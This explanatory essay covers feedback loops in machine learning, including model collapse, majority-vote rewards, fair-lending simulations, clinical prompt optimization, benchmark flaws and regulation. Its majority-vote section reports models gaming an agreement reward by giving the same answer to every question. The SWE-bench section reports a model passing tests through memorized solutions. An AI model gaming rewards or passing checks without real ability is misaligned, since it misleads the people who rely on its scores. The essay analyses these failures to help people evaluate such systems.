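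Using a definition of the second kind, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in 2024 that even a small share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of collapse in the literature and argued that some conflict. Javaji and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Barzilai and Shamir that, under certain conditions, collapse can occur even when the original data remain in the training set.

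### The effect of temperature

The bell-curve example assumes that the samples follow the fitted distribution. Developers often make a model's output less random by lowering the temperature, which makes common outputs more likely and rare ones less likely. In *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) analysed how this affects repeated training.

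In Marchi and colleagues' model, each generated output joins the original data in the training set. At a temperature of 1, the model produces each output as often as it appears in the data so far. This is essentially the patrol urn for two districts with equal crime, so each output's share of the data settles, but at a value that depends partly on chance. They prove that at any other temperature, the model degenerates unless enough outside data arrive at each step. Below 1, it ends up producing only a small set of outputs. Above 1, it ends up producing a large set of outputs equally often, regardless of how common they were at first.

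For example, suppose 60% of the original texts call a drink "soda" and 40% call it "pop". A temperature of ½ squares each probability and rescales the results, so the model writes "soda" with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. As its output accumulates in the training data, the share of "soda" rises. Without random variation, it would reach 68% when the training set has doubled in size, 89% when it is ten times as large and 99% when it is a hundred times as large, at which point the original texts make up only 1% of it.

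New human texts can prevent this without restoring the right share. If they make up half of everything added and 60% of them say "soda", the share of "soda" across all the texts settles at 75%. At that point the model writes "soda" 90% of the time, and the average of 90% and 60% is 75%. Both words survive, but the model still exaggerates how common "soda" is.

### Rewards for agreeing with the majority

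For a question with one right answer, favouring the most common output can help, since the majority answer is often more accurate than a single answer. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues trained language models by having them answer each question many times and rewarding every answer that matched the most common one. This more than doubled one model's score on the AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, without using an answer key.

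To see where such gains come from, suppose a model is asked ten questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. It gives the right answer 60% of the time on seven of them and 30% of the time on the other three, so its average accuracy is 51%. If training rewards the majority answer to each question until the model always gives it, average accuracy rises to 70%, but accuracy on the three harder questions falls from 30% to zero.

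If the majority had been right on only four of the ten questions, accuracy would have fallen from 42% to 40%. In both cases the average reward rises from well below 100% to 100%. If training on one question doesn't affect the answers to others, training raises accuracy only when the share of questions the majority gets right is higher than the model's initial accuracy.

In the first case, a majority vote among many answers would have been right on 70% of the questions before any training. Training mainly lets the model reach that accuracy with a single answer. Zuo and colleagues nevertheless reported scores above the initial majority vote's, which is possible if what a model learns from questions where the majority was right also helps it with the others.

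In 2025, Shafayat and colleagues found that rewarding a model for agreement among its answers to a question initially produced gains comparable to training on correct answers. With longer training, however, the reward could favour confident wrong answers, and accuracy could collapse while the reward stayed high. A model can earn the full reward by giving the same final answer, such as 1, to every question. Its answers to each question then all receive the same reward, so training no longer pushes it towards a different answer.

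The reward measures only agreement, so this can raise it just as real progress does. Early in training, a right answer often attracts agreement because different lines of reasoning lead to it. Later, the model may produce agreement directly, without reasoning about the question. One way to delay this is to use fixed majority answers from an earlier version of the model. The model can then no longer raise its reward by changing the majority answer, although it will still learn any mistakes in the fixed answers.

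## How can the outcome of a loop be judged apart from its stability?

Training that rewards agreement can settle on a model that answers 1 to every question. To judge whether a loop's result is good, we need a standard for a good outcome and a test that uses evidence from outside the loop.

### Four standards for one outcome

Suppose a city uses software to decide where its ambulances wait between calls. The software keeps adjusting the plan to reduce the average response time. After some months the plan stops changing, and the average response time is 9 minutes. The invented figures below compare this result with four standards.

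| Standard | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error against a target | The city promised 8 minutes and achieves 9 | Fails by 1 minute |
| Gap to the best achievable outcome | No plan with these ambulances could average less than 8.8 minutes | Passes, within 0.2 minutes |
| Regret against a fixed alternative | The average over the whole first year was 9.2 minutes, and the old plan would have averaged 9.6 | Passes, ahead by 0.4 minutes |
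| Effect on each group over time | Since the old plan, the centre has improved from 9 to 7.5 minutes and the outskirts have worsened from 12 to 15 | Fails the outskirts |

The centre has 80% of the emergencies, so the overall average improves even though the outskirts wait 3 minutes longer.

Regret is the loop's average cost over a period minus the average cost of one fixed alternative over the same period. Because it includes the early months, when the plan was still changing, a loop can end with a better plan than the old one and still have positive regret for the year.

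Each standard needs information that may be hard to get. If a city misses a target, the target may simply have been unrealistic. Measuring the gap to the best outcome, which the price of anarchy expresses as a ratio, requires knowing the best outcome, and data collected under one plan usually can't show how another would perform. Regret is easier to measure, but beating a bad alternative proves little. To measure effects on groups, someone has to decide which groups to compare and for how long.

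### A fair lending rule that lowers credit scores

A rule can treat groups equally when a bank applies it and harm one of them later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a bank that uses credit scores to decide who gets a loan. Borrowers who repay gain points and borrowers who default lose points, so each round of lending changes the scores that the bank sees in the next. In their simulation, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting costs 150:

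expected change = 75 × chance of repaying − 150 × chance of defaulting.

A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repaying is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank makes money only on people whose chance of repaying is above 80%.

Suppose a small group has 100 members and a large group has 900. In the small group, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, compared with 60% in the large group. Everyone else has a 50% chance. A bank that simply maximizes profit lends only to the people with a 90% chance, and the small group's average score rises by 10.5 points.

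Suppose the bank has to lend to the same share of each group, a rule called demographic parity. Its cheapest option is to keep lending to 60% of the large group and do the same for the small group. This means lending to 40 people in the small group who each have only a 50% chance of repaying, and the group's average score falls by 4.5 points. An auditor who compares lending rates will find them equal, but the small group will apply for its next loans with a lower average score.

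Liu and colleagues ran their simulation on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, for Black and white Americans. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, lending to both groups at equal rates lowered the Black group's average score. Lending to the same share of those who would repay in each group did not lower it, and neither did maximizing profit. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the three rules lowered the average.

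Liu and colleagues proved that both fairness rules can raise, lower or preserve a group's average score, depending on the circumstances. Maximizing profit can't lower the average as long as the bank lends only to people whose expected scores would rise, but it may exclude many others who would also have gained. Fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how many people in a group would repay. Pagan and colleagues note that such rules often work well at first and less well after several rounds, because their designers assume the population doesn't change.

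Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct method, which is to raise the disadvantaged group's scores as much as possible within a limit on lost profit. To do this, the bank would need an accurate model of how loans change scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) replaces the model with records of what happened to people after an existing system's decisions, such as how much they later saved. This requires fewer assumptions, but someone has to follow people long enough to collect the records.

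### Who chooses the standard

Calculations can show that a lending rule raises profits and lowers a group's scores, but they can't show whether that is acceptable. Their results also depend on what researchers choose to count. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) points out that Liu and colleagues use credit scores as a proxy for financial well-being. In their main model, being refused a loan has no effect on a person, although someone who needs a car to get to work could lose their job without one. Liu and colleagues also look only one round ahead, which may be too short to see whether a group recovers.

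The person who writes the objective often chooses the standard, perhaps without noticing. A city that sets its software to minimize the average response time has decided that saving 1.5 minutes in each of four emergencies outweighs losing 3 minutes in a fifth. An engineer may have chosen the average because it was easy to calculate, but that choice determines whose emergencies matter, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. The people who decide should answer to residents of both areas, as an elected council does.

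Sometimes different people control different standards. *SAGE* (2026) describes a mental-health chatbot whose instructions a program rewrites in cycles. The program promotes new versions according to how many users return the next day. Separate software looks for unsafe replies, and clinical experts review every version before any user sees it. In eight cycles the experts edited none of the versions, so their role was to approve or reject them. The number of returning users is still a questionable measure of success for this product, since a user who feels better may have no reason to come back.

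### Restarts and disturbances

The cheapest test of a settled loop is often to run it again from different starting states. If a share q of starts ends well, then k independent restarts include at least one good result with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If each random start succeeds with probability q = 10%, 22 restarts give a 90% chance of at least one good result. For the mixture of 32 groups, where EM succeeds from at most about 0.02% of random starts, the same chance requires at least 11,500 restarts.

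Restarts also show how much a result depends on chance. Simulating the equal-crime patrol urn 20 times would produce widely scattered patrol shares, which would show that no single share is a measurement of crime.

However, restarts help find a good result only if we can recognize one. This is easy with k-means, because the sum of squared distances is the objective itself. If the score is an imperfect proxy, choosing the best of many restarts has the same problem as best-of-n. Restarts also can't detect an error that affects every run. The heating loop, for example, ends at 18 degrees however often we restart it. Some processes can't be restarted at all. A city can't rerun last year with its ambulances in different places, so it would have to use a simulator, which may be wrong.

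Another test is to disturb the loop deliberately and measure the outcome while the disturbance lasts. Checking only whether the loop returns to its previous state measures stability, and the heating loop would pass that check. If the city moves two ambulances to the outskirts for a month and records response times there and in the area they left, it learns how another plan performs, even if the software then moves them back. The drawback of this kind of exploration is that some patients may wait longer during the test.

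A small disturbance can miss a better outcome that a large one would reach. In the example of the employer and the two groups, a temporary subsidy of $1,500 permanently raised the second group's training rate. A subsidy of $500 would raise it only from 40% to 45%, so the employer would keep rejecting applicants with unclear results, and the rate would fall back when the subsidy ended. A government that tried only the smaller subsidy might wrongly conclude that no lasting improvement was possible.

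### Comparisons with people outside the loop

The operator of a loop can measure its effect on people by keeping a randomly chosen group out of it and later comparing them with the people in it. Random choice makes the two groups similar at the start, so a large difference between them later is probably due to the loop.

The result depends on what the outside group gets instead. The chatbot's developers compared each new version with the current one. The first version they promoted increased next-day returns by 5.91%, with an estimated 88% probability that it was really better. These comparisons help the developers choose between versions, but they would need to include a group of people who didn't use the chatbot to show whether people are better off with it than without it.

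This test also misses effects that reach the outside group. Drivers who don't use a navigation service still sit in the traffic jams it causes. The Los Angeles policing trial had a similar problem with its shared crime records.

A reliable comparison can require a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in loan defaults from 10% to 9%, at the usual 5% significance level, a bank needs about 13,500 borrowers in each group. To detect the same fall among a minority who make up a tenth of its borrowers, it needs ten times as many borrowers overall. The comparison also raises an ethical problem, since the operator may be withholding something useful from the outside group.

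### Independent data

Independent data can reveal errors in the loop's own records. Suppose a third of patients in the outskirts stop calling ambulances and get a lift to hospital instead. The recorded average response time then falls from 9.0 to about 8.6 minutes, although no ambulance arrives any sooner. The software also receives fewer calls from the outskirts, which further weakens the case for stationing ambulances there. Hospital admission records would show the patients who arrived by car. Lum and Isaac similarly used a national health survey to check Oakland's drug-crime records.

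Independent data can have gaps of their own. Some people don't admit to drug use in surveys, and hospital records leave out patients who never reached the hospital. Collecting new data can also be expensive.

Test data stay independent only if the loop doesn't use them. If a developer tests every revision on the same data and keeps whichever scores best, those data help guide the loop. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes a safer procedure for a program that extracts information from hospital discharge summaries. Its loop rewrites the instructions wherever three versions of the program systematically disagree. It stops after five rounds, or earlier if a round reduces disagreement by less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then freeze the instructions and test them once on data that the loop hasn't used. This test measures how well the result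 carries over to new cases, while the stopping rule only determines when the loop ends.

### Looking where the loop hasn't looked

A few targeted observations corrected the simulated search described earlier, but the experimenters already knew where to look. People who run real loops usually don't know this, although they can often see where they lack data.

A bank, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. Suppose a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $400. The bank could lend to 200 refused applicants chosen at random. If 70% of them repay, it loses $10,000 and learns the repayment rate among refused applicants to within about 6 percentage points. If 85% repay, it earns $5,000 and learns that it has been turning away profitable customers.

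The borrowers take a risk too. Under Liu and colleagues' figures, a repayment rate of 70% would raise the borrowers' average score by 7.5 points, but the 60 who defaulted would each lose 150 points. A repayment rate below two thirds would lower the average. Such a test also covers only the options someone thought to include, so it wouldn't show, for instance, whether smaller loans would suit these applicants better.

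### Picking a past version

Many loops produce a series of versions, and the user can choose one other than the last. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied such a loop at Massachusetts General Hospital in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. Their system, Pythia, uses one language model in several roles to decide whether a patient's notes mention a symptom, explain the mistakes, and rewrite the instructions for the next round.

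Cagan and colleagues ran seven rounds for each of three symptoms, using 200 notes for development and another 200 for validation. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 if the system flags all the right notes and no others, and 0 if it flags none of the right ones.

They also tried two ways of making the system more reliable. A "guiding agent" monitored each round, and when the results didn't improve, told the system to try another direction. A "selector agent" waited until all seven rounds were over and chose the version with the best F1 on the development notes. The validation scores were:

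| Symptom | Share of notes | First version | Seventh version | Best with guiding agent | Chosen by selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The share of real brain fog cases that Pythia found kept swinging between 0% and 100%. In the third and sixth rounds it found none, but its accuracy was still 95% to 97%, because about 97% of the notes don't mention brain fog. Anyone who judged it by accuracy would have thought it was working well.

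The guiding agent produced the best development score for brain fog, 0.47, but a validation score of zero. It helped the system fit the development notes more closely without making it better at recognizing brain fog in other notes. The selector did better than the guiding agent on two symptoms and equally well on the third.

However, the selector chose the first version every time, so stopping after one round would have given the same results. For brain fog, the second version would have scored 0.44, but the selector didn't choose it because the development notes contained so few cases. The validation notes also contained few cases, only about six, so all the brain fog scores are uncertain. Cagan and colleagues report that the selected version beat an expert's word list by 331% on brain fog, but that list had flagged every note.

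They also describe the decline as worse for rarer symptoms. Brain fog had the most extreme swings, but shortness of breath, the most common symptom, lost 45% of its F1 score between the first and last rounds, while chest pain lost 17%.

Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends, in a summary of the study, "Let it run, then pick the best outcome." That is sensible when trying a version is harmless, as it was with these stored notes, but it would be bad advice if each version affected patients. The study tested only one way of steering, and others may work better. For medical agents, *Improving the Improver* (2026) proposes a method that considers current errors, past results and likely risks before each change, and has a separate judge decide whether to adopt it.

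In other experiments, later rounds also added little. *From Answers to Policies* (2026) ran two programs that improve instructions on the same 50 clinical cases. One found its final version after 86 of 2,066 runs, and the other had its best validation score at the 7th of 55 checkpoints. On one set of tasks in *SAGE*, validation accuracy fell sharply in later rounds while training accuracy kept rising. The version with the best validation score also did best on the final test.

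A version picked because it has the highest past score tends to be worse than that score suggests. If 16 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), a program retested its best version on one task and got a score 4.2 points lower. On a set of maths problems, it submitted a new version that combined what had worked before, instead of choosing by validation score. The new version scored 52.0% on the final test, and the version with the best validation score got 49.3%. The difference is only four answers out of 150, so it is weak evidence against picking by score.

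### When the external check is wrong

An external check can have errors of its own. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers have widely used to compare models. Each problem comes from a real fault in open-source software, and a model solves it by writing a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 candidates, three experts to each problem.

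OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

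The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. These problems were more likely than the others to have unfair tests, so the rate doesn't apply to all 500. The audit does show that at least 82 of the 500, or about 16%, are flawed. It was less suited to finding tests that accept wrong code, because such tests would make a problem look easy and keep it out of the sample.

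OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included memorized details from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for. A model that had memorized the original solution could therefore pass where a good programmer would fail. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI concluded that such gains no longer reflected real improvements in programming ability.

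Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now rates the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI had recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but according to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that set's 731 public problems too. A developer who replaces a faulty check therefore has to examine the new one just as carefully, including some of the problems that models solve easily.

### What regulators require

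Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loop. According to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, biased data may lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs.

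The Act doesn't require these systems to converge, so a loop that settles on a biased result could break the rule, while one that keeps changing could comply. The rule is closer to an outcome standard, but it doesn't define how much bias is acceptable or how to measure it. Article 15(1) separately requires consistent performance, which is a kind of stability, throughout a system's life. It also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so a consistently inaccurate system would still fail.

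These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and ambulance dispatch. The later one covers AI in products that already need safety approval. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* gives August 2027 for those products because it is a copy of the rules from before the amendment. The high-risk list doesn't include rent-setting software or video recommendations, so Article 15(4) wouldn't normally apply to the loops in those markets.

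The Act also requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after selling them. According to a recital published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring is key to addressing risks from systems that continue to learn. Companies must also report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to health, but a gradual increase in response times might never produce an incident clearly attributable to the software. The same recital excludes sensitive operational data held by police from this monitoring, which could make loops like the patrol urn harder for a software company to detect.

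In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalized guidance on planned changes to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

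For example, a company might plan to retrain a heart-scan program every year and release the new version only if it correctly identifies at least 90% of diseased hearts and 85% of healthy ones. These standards concern the program's accuracy, so a program that had stopped changing would still have to meet them. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that makes significant changes outside an authorized plan may need a new application.

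Such a test can still miss the effects of a feedback loop. If doctors order further examinations mainly for patients the program flags, hospitals will rarely discover the cases it misses. Some test scans of diseased hearts from those hospitals may then be wrongly labeled healthy, so a new version that repeats the old one's mistakes could pass. To prevent this, the company could pay for full examinations of a random sample of patients, including those the program has cleared.
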